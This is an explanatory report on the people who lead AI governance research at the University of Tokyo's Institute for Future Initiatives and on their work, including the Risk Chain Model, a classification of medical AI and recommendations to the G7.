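# Who leads AI governance work at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives

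## The institute and its directors since 2019

The Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), in Japanese Mirai Vision Kenkyu Center, is an interdisciplinary research centre that the University of Tokyo founded in April 2019 to study problems that will shape future society and to advise governments, companies and the public based on the results. Its researchers work on subjects including climate change, energy, security and ageing. Some work on AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices a society uses to guide artificial intelligence.

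Directing the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) is a different job from leading its AI research, since AI is one of the institute's many subjects. Kensuke Fukushi, who became director in April 2023, is an environmental engineer. Hideaki Shiroyama was director for at least part of the time before that. Shiroyama and Arisa Ema are among the researchers behind the institute's AI work. Biographies of such people tend to mix posts at the institute, posts elsewhere in the university and seats on government panels, so a reader can easily conclude that whoever has the highest title runs the AI research.

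### The merger and the place of AI

IFI combined the university's policy institute, the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI), with the Integrated Research System for Sustainability Science (IR3S), which studied how human activity and the natural environment can coexist over the long run. Both already had wide international networks, and the university expected the merger to strengthen its scholars' links with the outside world.

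The first director, Kiichi Fujiwara, made the case for the merger in the 2019 edition of the institute's brochure, *Creating a Sustainable Future Society*. He wrote that the public had come to distrust universities and that some people suspected academics did research only for one another. His answer was a think tank inside the university, staffed by people with a record in basic research. They would offer society realistic options, then work with government, business and civil society until a proposal became policy. His message gave priority to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015, and it did not mention AI.

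The university divided the new institute into seven research divisions:

- Sustainable Development Goals
- Sustainability
- Innovation Systems
- Technology and Risk Governance
- Security Studies
- Universities and Social Systems
- Collaborative and Sponsored Research

Each division contained several research units, which did the research. IFI's recommendations on AI policy appeared under the name of one of these units, the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, which is two levels below the director.

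As director, Shiroyama listed the use of digital technology and AI among the world's pressing issues in the 2021 edition of *Creating a Sustainable Future Society*, alongside regional conflict, health and the human relationship with the environment. AI was more prominent a year later, when IFI and the Toyota Foundation, a Japanese grant-maker, advertised a joint research post in *つながりがデザインする未来の社会システム* (2022; roughly, "future social systems designed by connections"). They described three flagship projects at IFI, the first of which was to design a vision for an AI society. The other two concerned local communities and their ecology, and security and peacebuilding. For that year's post, they particularly hoped for applicants who studied how AI and other technologies affect policy, international relations and security.

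The institute changed its director and reorganised its research divisions on 1 April 2023, according to its announcement, *Change of the Director / Reorganisation of Research Divisions*. It went from seven divisions to four, three of them new. Fukushi wrote in the 2023 edition of *Creating a Sustainable Future Society* that he wanted researchers to talk to each other more, each division to produce more and be more visible, and the institute to have a clearer direction.

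| Division since April 2023 | Remit |
|---|---|
| Global Governance | Climate change, conflict, sustainable development, and security in a broad sense that includes food and energy |
| Co-creation of Communities | Local problems such as energy, health care and conservation, studied together with the communities concerned |
| Innovation and Governance | Policy, management and social design for science and technology, including ethical, legal and social issues |
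| Collaborative and Sponsored Research | Projects with companies, other universities, local governments and civic groups |

Technology and Risk Governance is no longer a separate division. The closest match for AI governance is now Innovation and Governance, because its remit covers the ethical, legal and social issues of new technology. The new structure has lasted. In their 2026 call of the same title, IFI and the Toyota Foundation introduced the institute through its three thematic divisions, where the 2022 call had used its flagship projects. No division has ever had AI in its name, so the leader of the AI work has to be found among the units below the divisions.

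### Who holds which post

The director (*sentā-chō*) heads the institute and speaks for it. The vice directors (*fuku-sentā-chō*), whose title some English pages translate as "deputy director", rank below the director. In February 2026, the institute's *Organization* page listed Katsuya Iijima, Seita Emori and Ichiro Sakata as vice directors. A unit head leads one research unit and is much more closely involved in the research than the director.

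Full-time faculty have their main post at IFI, while affiliated faculty have theirs elsewhere in the university and hold a second appointment at IFI. Visiting faculty come from outside the university. "Project" in a title, as in "project professor", marks a fixed-term post.

The institute's *People* page listed 40 core faculty in January 2026, 26 of them in project posts. Neither Shiroyama nor Ema was among the 40. In April 2025, the Japanese members' page, *メンバー*, listed both as affiliated faculty, Shiroyama from the Graduate School of Public Policy and Ema from Tokyo College, another institute of the university. The law professor Jyouji Shishido was also listed as affiliated. Affiliated professors can still hold high office at IFI, as Sakata did when he was both a vice director and an affiliated member.

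Most of the evidence on how much the director decides comes from the steering committee, which the director chairs and whose 22 members come from IFI and other faculties. The institute publishes short minutes of the committee's meetings. The minutes for 20 January 2026, *令和７年度 第９回未来ビジョン研究センター運営委員会 議事要旨* (2026), record a 65-minute meeting chaired by Fukushi. The committee approved the results of five faculty searches, the hiring of a project researcher, three items of research funding and one policy recommendation. It also renewed the terms of visiting faculty and dealt with a long list of joint appointments.

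The committee also closed three research units (minutes of 11 March 2025) and approved a cooperation agreement with the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (minutes of 15 April 2025). At a meeting that June, staff presented the annual accounts and the budget, and Iijima reported on an agreement with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

So the director presides over decisions about who works at IFI, which units exist and which recommendations go out in its name. The minutes don't show what, if anything, the director can decide alone. Another University of Tokyo centre, which works on diversity and inclusion, sets out its steering committee's rules in the *東京大学多様性包摂共創センター運営委員会規則* (2024). Under those rules, the centre's director automatically chairs the committee, and ordinary business passes by a majority of the members present. IFI may well work the same way, but those rules don't apply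 to it.

The minutes also do not connect the director to any particular AI research. They record how many policy recommendations the committee approved, but not their subjects.

### The succession of directors

Three people have certainly directed the institute. The dates below are those that a dated document supports.

| Director | Field | Dates on record |
|---|---|---|
| Kiichi Fujiwara | International and comparative politics | From the founding on 1 April 2019; still director on 3 December 2020 |
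| Hideaki Shiroyama | Public administration; science and technology policy | Director in 2021; chaired the steering committee on 14 April 2021 and 14 March 2022 |
| Kensuke Fukushi | Environmental engineering | From 1 April 2023; still listed as director in February 2026 |

Fujiwara was director from the day the institute was founded, which is the date its *News* page for 2019 gives for his message as director. It is less clear when he left. Tokyo Forum's *FUJIWARA Kiichi* (2020), a speaker profile for a conference that December, still lists him as director. By 14 April 2021 Shiroyama was chairing the steering committee, according to the minutes of that day's meeting. It was the committee's first meeting of the Japanese fiscal year, which begins on 1 April, and the agenda included a report on how the institute would be run in the coming year. A handover on 1 April 2021 would fit this evidence,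 but the documents show only that it happened between December 2020 and 14 April 2021.

The end of Shiroyama's term is even less certain. The minutes of 14 March 2022 record him as chair, which is good evidence that he was still director, since Fukushi held both roles. Fukushi was appointed more than a year later, and the notice of that appointment does not name the outgoing director. Shiroyama may have stayed until 31 March 2023, but none of these documents establishes it. The exact dates can be checked on the institute's "Past Directors" page, which is linked from the menu of its *News* page for 2021.

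Fukushi's tenure is better documented, including by sources outside the institute. In 2025 RIKEN, Japan's large national research organisation, signed an agreement with the University of Tokyo and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research on research infrastructure for protecting the global commons, such as the climate. RIKEN's *President's activities 2025* (2025) identifies Fukushi as IFI's director at the ceremony on 18 July. The steering committee heard about the timetable for choosing the next director on 9 December 2024, according to its minutes, and Fukushi was still in the chair the following April. This suggests that he was reappointed for a second term from spring 2025.

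Fukushi is probably still director in December 2026, but the latest dated evidence is from early that year, in the January committee meeting and the February list of officers. The changes of 2021 and 2023 and the selection round before April 2025 suggest a two-year term, in which case his present term would run to March 2027. That is a guess from three intervals, so it cannot rule out an early departure or fill the gap at the end of Shiroyama's time.

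### Shiroyama's titles

The posts listed in Shiroyama's biographies are easy to mix up. He directed PARI from 2010 to 2014 and was dean of the Graduate School of Public Policy from 2014 to 2016. PARI later became part of IFI, so "former director of the policy institute" can be mistaken for a reference to IFI, which was created five years after he stopped directing PARI.

Shiroyama's first known office at IFI was deputy director, from 2019 to March 2021. The dates come from *SHIROYAMA Hideaki*, a profile at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a Japanese policy research body where he was a faculty fellow. RIETI describes the information as correct at the end of 2023, but the list of past posts leaves out his IFI directorship. His signed message in the 2021 brochure shows that he did serve as director, and the March 2021 end date makes sense if he moved up from deputy.

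*Shiroyama Hideaki*, a University of Tokyo page for a joint project with Hitachi, lists Shiroyama as vice director without giving dates. The page carries a project label for 2023 to 2025, but by RIETI's dates he had left that post at least two years before 2023. He could have returned to it, but he was not among the three vice directors in early 2026, and the simpler explanation is that nobody updated the old text.

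The Tokyo Foundation, a private policy institute, makes the opposite error. Its biography *Hideaki Shiroyama* (2024), updated on 8 May 2024, describes him in the present tense as "the director of the Institute for Future Initiatives". Fukushi had then been in office for 13 months, and the minutes of 15 March 2024 record Fukushi as chair of the steering committee. The institute's own documents should carry more weight here than an outside biography, whose update date shows only that something on the page changed that day.

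Even the institute's own pages differ on Iijima's title. The *People* page listed Iijima only as a professor in January 2026, while the *Organization* page a month later listed Iijima as a vice director. This could reflect a promotion or just a choice of which title to print. Shiroyama's position in these years is not in doubt. The minutes of 12 June 2025 list him as a member of the steering committee, with Fukushi as chair, and the *Organization* page lists him only as a professor from the Graduate School of Public Policy.

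## The researchers who run the AI governance work

Hideaki Shiroyama and Arisa Ema have both led AI governance research at IFI, at different levels. Shiroyama directed the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, which studies many technologies. Ema ran the unit's AI Governance Project until she moved to Tokyo College in November 2023. Ema is the better answer to who leads the AI work itself, although her main post is no longer at IFI.

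### The unit and its AI project

The unit is older than IFI. *Technology Governance Policy Research Unit*, a page from the unit's former home, PARI, gives the founding date as 18 December 2008 and names Shiroyama as director. The page describes the unit as of about 2019, so Shiroyama led it shortly before the merger but may not have done so from the start.

The unit looks for ways to regulate new technology that reduce its risks without stalling research. It mainly uses a form of technology assessment, in which researchers study a technology's likely effects on society, consult the people with a stake in it and set out options for policymakers. Nuclear power law was an early example.

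The Institute for Future Initiatives kept the unit's statement of purpose unchanged. Its page for the unit lists the AI Governance Project first, ahead of projects on energy, climate engineering, food safety, and space and cyber risk. Shiroyama is listed first among the 23 members and probably still leads the unit, though nobody has the title of head. Seven members are visiting researchers, and several others have their main posts at other universities or, in one case, at the Japanese space agency.

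In its entry for the *AI Governance Project*, the University of Tokyo gives one name, Ema's, with her IFI title of associate professor. That dates the entry to between 2021 and 2023. The project's aim was to give companies, universities and public bodies, in Japan and abroad, a common place to discuss the ethical, legal and social issues of AI and robotics. It had five study groups:

- AI services and their risks
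- Life with cybernetic avatars, the robots or virtual figures that people control remotely
- Visions of a future AI society
- AI in medicine
- The governance of memory and forgetting

Its partners included the electronics company NEC, the consulting group Deloitte Tohmatsu and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings together governments and experts.

The project's start date is harder to establish. The earliest publications in the university's entry are from 2020, but one of the project's grants, from the Toyota Foundation, is numbered D18-ST-0008, which suggests it was awarded in 2018, before IFI existed. According to *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023), IFI's recommendations for that year's G7 summit, the Toyota Foundation paid for a platform on AI ethics and governance, and a government research grant that Shiroyama led also supported the work. IFI counted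 the research as part of its flagship project on an AI society. Ema was rapporteur and edited the recommendations, with help from a research assistant, Takako Ouchi. Most of the other people named in the document worked elsewhere and had given comments.

The cooperation continued after Ema's move. On 28 March 2024, IFI and Tokyo College jointly hosted a meeting for organisations putting AI governance into practice (University of Tokyo, *A Networking Event to Share AI Governance Practices and Challenges Event Report*, 2024). Another University of Tokyo (2024) event report from that month lists Shiroyama among the speakers and panellists, with Ema moderating under her Tokyo College title. In April 2024, the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives (2024) advertised a post in the unit in science, technology and innovation policy, on a contract renewable each year if the budget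 allowed. The advertised duties did not mention AI.

Some of Ema's later work has come out through Tokyo College instead. *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) advises organisations on how to report openly about their AI under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's framework for advanced AI. Fumiko Kudo and Toshiya Jitsuzumi had both commented on IFI's 2023 recommendations, so at least part of the project's network kept working with Ema after the move. IFI still lists the project but doesn't name a successor.

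### How Ema came to AI

Ema trained in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology and society shape each other. She first studied surveillance. As a student at the University of Tokyo, she won a prize for a paper on tracking children with radio tags, and her 2012 doctoral thesis was about public attitudes to surveillance technology.

Ema turned towards AI after a dispute in 2014, when the cover design of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal set off a public argument about gender. She was then at Kyoto University. In *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, a January 2017 discussion for a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, she explained that she had seen that people who studied the social effects of information technology had nowhere to meet the people who researched the technology. She and her colleagues founded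 a study group, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR), to bring the two groups together.

AIR members visited a hotel with robot staff and farms that had adopted information technology to see the technology in use. They also collected oral histories of the 1980s AI boom. In 2016 Ema and her co-authors published surveys that asked people with different interests in AI how far they would trust it with driving, nursing and disaster prevention. Ema told APF Canada, a Canadian foundation for relations with Asia, in 2020 that AIR had also written a technology assessment for the library of Japan's parliament.

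Ema said in the JST discussion that AIR had no leader, and that anyone with an interesting idea could form a team around it. Its formal structure was more hierarchical. She was principal investigator of a grant for a dialogue platform on AI ethics in 2015 and 2016, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *Ema Arisa*, an entry in the national database of researchers. She was also principal investigator of JST's *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility*, a project with 16 investigators from departments including informatics, engineering, social sciences and medicine. Its members wanted a platform free of commercial motives and policy preferences.

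Her method has three rules, which she set out for JST. Researchers should keep checking their own position and values, find out what is happening where people use the technology, and record how the discussion went. She was more interested in finding questions that everyone could work on than in producing solutions. She worried that if engineers optimised systems for today's values, the benefits would go to a small group and inequality would grow. The method is slow. AIR spent a year building trust among people from very different professional cultures.

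At IFI she worked in a similar way. In the University of Tokyo's *A “general health practitioner” of AI and society* (2020), she compared herself to a family doctor who refers people to specialists in technology, law, policy or business. She preferred to form small, short-lived groups and recruit colleagues for each theme. The project's study groups fit that description. This arrangement depends heavily on the person who convenes the groups, which may be why IFI has not named a new leader for the project.

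By 2023 her questions were closer to those of regulators. In the IFI working paper *AI ガバナンスの課題と展望* ("AI governance: challenges and prospects"), Ema (2023) argued that turning AI principles into practice means dealing with disagreements about values. Institutions therefore need shared policies, or at least systems that work together, while respecting each other's differences. She also argued that how people and machines should divide decisions depends on the AI's accuracy, human value judgements and the setting, so the people involved have to work it out together.

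### Her posts and the missing year

| Dates | Ema's main post |
|---|---|
| April 2012 – March 2015 | Assistant professor, Hakubi Center, Kyoto University |
| April 2015 – March 2018 | Assistant professor, College of Arts and Sciences, University of Tokyo |
| April 2018 – March 2019 | Assistant professor, PARI |
| April 2019 – March 2021 | Assistant professor, IFI |
| April 2021 – October 2023 | Associate professor, IFI |
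| Since November 2023 | Associate professor, Tokyo College |

These dates come from Ema's online CV, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, apart from one correction. The CV lists her assistant professorship at IFI as ending in March 2020, a year before her next IFI post begins. For the year between, it lists only two visiting positions, one at AIST, a national institute for industrial research, and one at RIKEN that she has held since 2017.

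She was at IFI that year too. The National Institute of Informatics' national database lists her there as a project lecturer in fiscal 2020, which ran from April 2020 to March 2021. (English biographies translate this rank as "assistant professor".) In its Tokyo College profile of Ema, the University of Tokyo dates the IFI post from 2019 to 2021 and describes her AIST role as research support adviser. *Arisa Ema*, a biography from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, lists her at the University of Tokyo and AIST at the same time. The database is imperfect, since it places her at PARI a year earlier than her CV does, but the two biographies support it here. The CV's "2020" is most likely a mistake for 2021.

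Ema led the AI governance project at the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) until late 2023. She was still on IFI's list of affiliated faculty in March 2026, and the national database gives Tokyo College as her main post for that year. There isn't enough evidence to call her the current head of AI governance at IFI.

### Shiroyama's ideas on governing technology

Shiroyama studied the risks of other technologies for years before he turned to AI. RIETI's list of his publications includes studies of nuclear safety before and after the Fukushima accident, international car standards and the social effects of nanotechnology. He treats AI as one case in a wider theory of how societies manage technologies with both benefits and dangers.

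He set out that theory in 新興技術ガバナンスの構造 ("The structure of emerging technology governance"), a working paper that the Institute for Future Initiatives published in March 2023. It compares AI with new biotechnology and identifies five difficulties for governments:

1. The technology may develop faster than the rules.
2. Its uses spread into many sectors, and with AI this happens in all of them at once.
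3. Public concerns widen from safety to human rights, fairness, security and the environment.
4. General principles have to become practice, which requires knowledge of each setting.
5. Technologies merge, as when AI speeds up biological research, including research that could serve weapons.

Much of the paper is about the first two. Shiroyama says governments that try to look ahead face a dilemma the scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control while it is new, but its effects become clear only after it has become hard to control. Shiroyama proposes detecting problems early and having a way to feed that knowledge back into how people use the technology. This gives him a reason to favour soft law, meaning guidelines and standards without legal force, because governments can revise it quickly. He accepts its weaknesses, including poor enforcement, doubtful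 legitimacy and less predictability for those who have to follow it.

To address the wide range of AI uses, Shiroyama distinguishes vertical rules, which cover one sector such as medicine or transport, from horizontal rules, which cover a technology wherever people use it. The same choice arose over genetically modified crops. The United States judged each product by its own properties, while the European Union regulated everything made by genetic modification as a separate category. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when he wrote, is also horizontal. Shiroyama observes that sectors with strong safety needs already have binding law, so using soft law for the horizontal rules can be a practical way to avoid clashes between the two. He also suspects that horizontal rules are becoming more important as AI turns into shared infrastructure.

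He looks at incident reporting, audits, and education and training as ways to put principles into practice. Each has problems. Compulsory reporting, for instance, could discourage companies from admitting near misses, but a voluntary scheme may not work either.

The paper is more useful as a survey of the options than as evidence for any one of them. Shiroyama draws mostly on other people's case studies, and he doesn't test whether soft law has changed what AI companies do. He also leaves open what determines the mix of vertical and horizontal rules in a given country.

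### The joint grant

The working paper came out of the largest documented collaboration between Shiroyama and Ema, a government-funded project on the global governance of new information technology and biotechnology. Shiroyama was principal investigator, and Ema was one of six co-investigators. The project ran from April 2018 to March 2022 with a budget of about ¥34 million, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*.

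The researchers doubted that regulation by the state alone would be enough, because private companies were now doing much of the research, the technology was moving quickly and the kinds of risk were multiplying. They wanted to know which tasks governments should keep and which they could share with private bodies. Shiroyama (2023) explained in the final report, *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, that one group studied AI, another studied biotechnology, and a third compared the results with nuclear and space risks.

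The AI group compared governance across countries and sectors, developed a classification of medical AI and began the Risk Chain Model, a method for tracing the risks of an AI service. It also studied how countries such as Britain and the United Arab Emirates were responding to disinformation made with AI. Ema and Shiroyama wrote a Japanese book chapter on AI governance in 2020 and an English counterpart for the Council of Europe, both with Ema as first author. When the project ended, Ema wrote its closing paper on AI and Shiroyama wrote the one on emerging technologies as a whole. This broadly reflects how they divided the work. Ema knew the AI field and its people, and Shiroyama supplied the general framework and led the grant.

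Before IFI existed, they had also worked together on a 2017 paper about the unintended effects of digital technology. While at IFI, Ema ran a graduate course, the University of Tokyo's *AI and Society Dialogue*, with Shiroyama as a collaborator. In 2025, Ema taught two courses on AI and society at Shiroyama's home faculty, according to the Graduate School of Public Policy's *EMA, Arisa*.

### Other colleagues

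Takashi Matsumoto was a visiting researcher at IFI while working for the Deloitte AI Institute. In 2020 he and Ema presented a model for identifying risk controls in AI services, with Matsumoto as first author. They also worked together on how Japanese companies could make AI fairer and on a student workshop about facial recognition.

Makiko Matsuo, a project associate professor at the Graduate School of Public Policy, specialises in biotechnology and food safety. Matsuo was a co-investigator on Shiroyama's grant but wrote its closing paper on biotechnology, not AI. Her contribution to AI governance is mainly through the comparison between technologies, as in a 2022 webinar where Matsuo and Shiroyama (2022), in *Governance issues for the Reconstruction of the Science and Technology Policy System*, discussed AI and biotechnology together. (Yutaka Matsuo, who also commented on IFI's 2023 recommendations,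 is a different person, a professor of engineering at the university.)

The law professor Jyouji Shishido commented on the project's 2023 recommendations, which list the name as George Shishido, but isn't among the unit's 23 listed members.

As head of the AI legal group in a Japanese association of deep learning practitioners, Kit Kitamura commented on the same recommendations. Kitamura has since become a visiting researcher at IFI and also holds a post at Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to the AI Standards Hub's page *Kit Kitamura*.

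## The Risk Chain Model and the policy recommendations

The AI Governance Project's main practical tool is the Risk Chain Model (RCModel), a method for tracing how an AI service could cause harm and deciding who should do what about it. Takashi Matsumoto and Arisa Ema published it in English in July 2020 as IFI's Policy Recommendation No. 7, a month after the Japanese version. In 2020 the project also proposed a way to classify medical AI, and in 2023 it wrote two sets of recommendations for the G7.

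### How the Risk Chain Model works

*RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) criticizes the self-assessment checklists that governments had begun to make from AI principles. The European Commission's pilot version had 129 items. Because the main risks differ between services, a company working through a standard list may lose sight of the few that matter most to its own service.

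They also had a reason specific to Japan. A company like Google can collect the data, build the model and run the service itself. In Japan, separate companies often do these jobs, so they need a common way to discuss risks that none of them can handle alone.

The solution borrows from accounting. Under Japan's rules on financial reporting, a company worried about fictitious sales checks the customer's credit, then the delivery, then the customer's acceptance of the goods, and finally the unpaid balance. Any one check can fail, but a fake sale is unlikely to get past all four. Matsumoto and Ema wanted AI services to have the same kind of layered protection, spread over three layers:

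- **AI system:** the model, its data, the surrounding software and the computers it runs on
- **Service provider:** the organisation's code of conduct, its operations and its communication with users
- **User:** what the people using the service understand, what they do and the setting they work in

The Risk Chain Model has 38 elements in layers that separate tasks a single word can cover. For example, to make an AI decision "explainable", developers have to get the AI to output the basis for its decision, and the provider has to present that basis in a form people can follow. These tasks are separate elements, interpretability and understandability, in different layers.

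The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021) sets out five steps:

1. Define what the service is meant to achieve, including social aims such as safety.
2. List the scenarios that could prevent this, and choose the most important.
3. For each of these, link the elements involved into a chain.
4. Choose controls along the chain.
5. Combine the controls from all the scenarios into a list of duties for each party.

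Matsumoto and Ema suggest finding scenarios by reading published guidelines, studying past incidents and bringing together people from areas such as technology, law and sales. The group then ranks the scenarios by how much harm they could do and how likely they are. The chain follows the order in which the risk factors take effect. It can start in any layer and can branch or double back.

The provider doesn't need a control at every link. Some controls cost too much or depend on unavailable data, so it picks those that reduce the risk most and are practical to run. Two companies could draw the same chain and choose different controls because their contracts and technical skills differ.

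### A worked case: screening job applications

The group's first published case is about a fictional global firm, Company A, that uses AI to screen job applications. Its AI department trains a model on past application forms and their results. The model marks each new form as a pass or a fail and highlights the keywords that most affected the result. A recruiter considers this when making a decision, which the head of personnel has to approve. The model retrains every day, but a new version goes live automatically only if it gets at least 70% of its test cases right.

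In the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022), Company A's AI department is the developer and its human resources (HR) department is the service provider. The users are recruiters across the company's group, including its overseas subsidiaries.

The first step sets four aims for the service: to maintain hiring standards, cut costs, serve the whole group and recruit fairly. Company A also sets a precision target, which is that 70% of the applicants the AI passes should receive job offers. It doesn't measure how many good applicants the AI rejects, because it lacks the data. This is a serious gap for fairness, since the AI could meet the target while rejecting most of the good applicants from one group.

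The second step produces 16 risk scenarios. In one, recruiters rely too heavily on the AI. In another, an employee runs the system many times to find out which phrases earn a pass, then leaks them outside the company. The group drew chains for 11 of the 16, including the scenario in which the AI makes unfair predictions about a particular group. The third and fourth steps give that scenario a chain of eight links, each with a control:

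| Element | Control | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Data balance | Check the training data for bias | AI department |
| Generalisation | Check which features of an application carry the most weight | AI department |
| Fairness | Review the model's tendencies against the company's idea of fairness | Company A's HR department |
| Transparency | Make clear which groups the model may still mark down, for lack of data or other reasons | Company A's HR department |
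| Consensus | Agree with group companies that they are responsible for the final decision | Company A's HR department |
| Expectation | Understand the model's accuracy and whom it tends to mark down | Group company's HR department |
| Controllability | Consider leaving the decision to people | Group company's HR department |
| Proper use | Carry out recruitment appropriately | Individual recruiter |

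This chain runs in one direction, from developer to recruiter. In another scenario, nobody can properly judge the AI's performance for each type of job, and the chain goes back and forth. HR staff first set a target for each job. Developers then build the models, recruiters report back their results, and the HR department checks each model and has it retrained.

In the fifth step, the group combined the controls from all the scenarios. Company A's HR department had 14 duties and the AI department had eight. Top management approves the controls, the legal department runs a reporting desk, and internal auditors check the work. Most of the responsibility for making the AI safe therefore falls on people who didn't build it, which is the main point of the method.

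The case also has weaknesses. Job applicants, who have the most to lose from an unfair result, appear on the final chart only as providers of data, with no duties and no way to challenge a decision. Some of the controls are too vague to check, particularly the last one in the chain. Matsumoto and Ema were more specific in their 2020 version of the case, where they suggested balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data, removing gender and nationality from the model's inputs, and keeping a comparison of results by group. Even without gender as an input, a model can often infer it from other details on a form, so the comparison is probably the most useful of the three.

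### Who used the model, and its limits

IFI developed the cases with Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Services, part of the consulting group where Matsumoto worked. IFI's page *AI Governance Project AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group* lists 11 cases published between July 2021 and April 2022. Their subjects include unstaffed shops, loan decisions, cancer diagnosis, driverless buses and predictions of whether offenders will commit another crime. All the cases are fictional, though the engineering company Chiyoda helped with one about running an industrial plant.

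NEC is the best-documented outside user. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (Ito and Ito, 2024) describes a trial in NEC's training programme for AI specialists. Between April and July 2022, four students in two teams used the model to analyse imaginary AI services and discussed the results with researchers from the university. In interviews afterwards, the students' comments indicated that the model helped them notice risks they would otherwise have missed and see why the different parties had to agree on their roles. IFI, Deloitte and NEC presented the programme at a public webinar that December (Institute for Future Initiatives, *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー Risk Chain Model to Practice*, 2022).

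This is weak evidence. Four people took part, nobody compared them with students using another method, and NEC was evaluating its own joint research. The trial suggests that the model is a good aid to discussion, but it can't show whether AI services designed with the model cause less harm.

諸角有紗 (2021), a master's student at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested the model on a different problem, businesses that use and share data. The student added elements for the organisations that supply the data, then applied the adapted model to the plans of two unnamed cities. The first city's plan exposed problems with the model, and the student used a new procedure for the second.

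Matsumoto and Ema acknowledged that they had not yet worked out a systematic method for finding scenarios or drawing chains, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. They also acknowledged that the model covers only risks that someone has thought of. In areas such as transport and medicine, they thought that outside evaluators might be needed in addition to a company's own assessment.

None of the 11 published cases involves a general-purpose AI model or an AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own. Applying the method to either would be difficult. The first step is to define what a service is for, but a general-purpose model has many uses its developer can't foresee. An agent can choose its own sequence of actions, so there may be no stable order of events from which to draw a chain. A company could still analyse one use of a general-purpose model, such as a customer service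 chatbot, much as it would any other service.

The study group's page shows no such extension. It has version 1.0 of the guide, from June 2021, and its newest case is from April 2022.

### A classification for medical AI

The project's earlier Recommendation No. 2, *Proposal for Type Classification for Building Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), is also meant to give people from different professions a common language. It sorts medical AI into six types. Ema wrote it with Katsue Nagakura, a journalist at the medical information company M3 who also had a post at IFI, and Takanori Fujita of Keio University's medical school, after six seminars in 2019 with doctors, developers and officials.

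| Type | What the AI does | The doctor's part |
|---|---|---|
| A | Helps collect and enter patient information | Makes the medical decisions |
| B | Gives a second opinion | Makes a judgement first, independently of the AI |
| C | Analyses the case first | Uses the analysis to decide |
| D | Guides a doctor who isn't a specialist in the field | Treats the patient with the AI's support |
| E | Diagnoses or prescribes in a place such as a pharmacy | None, but another health professional takes part |
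| F | Diagnoses or prescribes anywhere, for example through a phone app | None |

Japan allowed only types A to C at the time. A December 2018 health ministry notice treated AI as support for a doctor, who had to make the final decision.

The classification was introduced because developers tended to describe medical AI by its accuracy, which gives a doctor or a patient little idea of how it will change treatment. In the fuller Japanese version, Ema and colleagues give the example of AI that looks for cancer in endoscope images. If it double-checks a doctor's finding, it is type B. If it points out a possible cancer during the examination, the same technology is type C and needs a different interface. A type B system can be useful even when it isn't very accurate, because it is meant to catch what the doctor missed.

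They called the categories "types" to avoid a comparison with the numbered levels for self-driving cars, which lead towards full automation. Medical professionals had told them that full automation should not be the goal for the time being. The types are therefore supposed to be independent, with the best choice depending on the situation.

The proposal isn't entirely consistent about this. It expects type B to be useful only during a transition, and argues that patient-centred medicine will eventually need types D to F as well. It also recommends giving patients the right to carry their own data between services, and designing type A systems so that researchers can reuse the records. The categories are still useful for describing who does what, but the recommendations favour more automation over time. M3 had a commercial interest in this, since it was expanding into AI diagnostic tools (M3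 (2020)).

### The 2023 recommendations to the G7

In 2023 Japan held the presidency of the G7, and the project turned from advising companies to advising governments. In its March recommendations, No. 21, the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives proposed two foundations for AI governance. Developers and users of AI should respect human rights and democratic values. Countries should also adapt AI principles to their own institutions and cultures, and to each field of use, while keeping as much in common as possible. The G7 would then take four actions:

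- adopt international standards for assessing and managing risk, and share examples of good practice
- support research on how people and AI can work together
- teach people how to use and govern AI
- support forums where governments, companies, researchers and citizens can discuss it

In support of these recommendations, the document argues that companies will be more willing to report accidents if they get something in return, such as certification, and that people can oversee an AI system only if it works at a speed they can follow. The document cites the Risk Chain Model as a source of risk scenarios and the medical types as a way to divide work between people and machines. An addendum on generative AI warns that models trained on the output of other models could entrench errors, and that strict early rules could shut small companies out of the market.

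The document, which Ema edited, also drew on a round-table discussion on 6 March. Those who gave feedback included Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, and Karine Perset, who led AI work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). David Leslie of Britain's Alan Turing Institute and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, also commented. The people who gave feedback didn't necessarily agree with everything in the final version.

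The September recommendations, No. 23, were more detailed. Ema developed them with Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN and Naonori Kato of the Next Generation Fundamental Policy Research Institute. Shiroyama and staff from Fujitsu, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and the telecoms company KDDI gave feedback. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) again calls for discussion forums. It also recommends that countries make their AI rules compatible but not identical, and pass new laws mainly where existing ones are unclear or vulnerable people need protection.

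Its third proposal is to spell out who is responsible for what. This extends the thinking behind the Risk Chain Model from three layers to eight kinds of participant, including data suppliers, public institutions and people affected by someone else's use of AI, such as the job applicants in the recruitment case. Developers would give reasonable information about their models to the companies that build on them, and companies that train models would pay their data suppliers appropriately. Many AI developers are start-ups selling to much larger companies, so governments would watch for unfair contracts. Insurance or victim support funds could compensate people for harm when it is hard to say who was at fault.

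### What the G7 adopted

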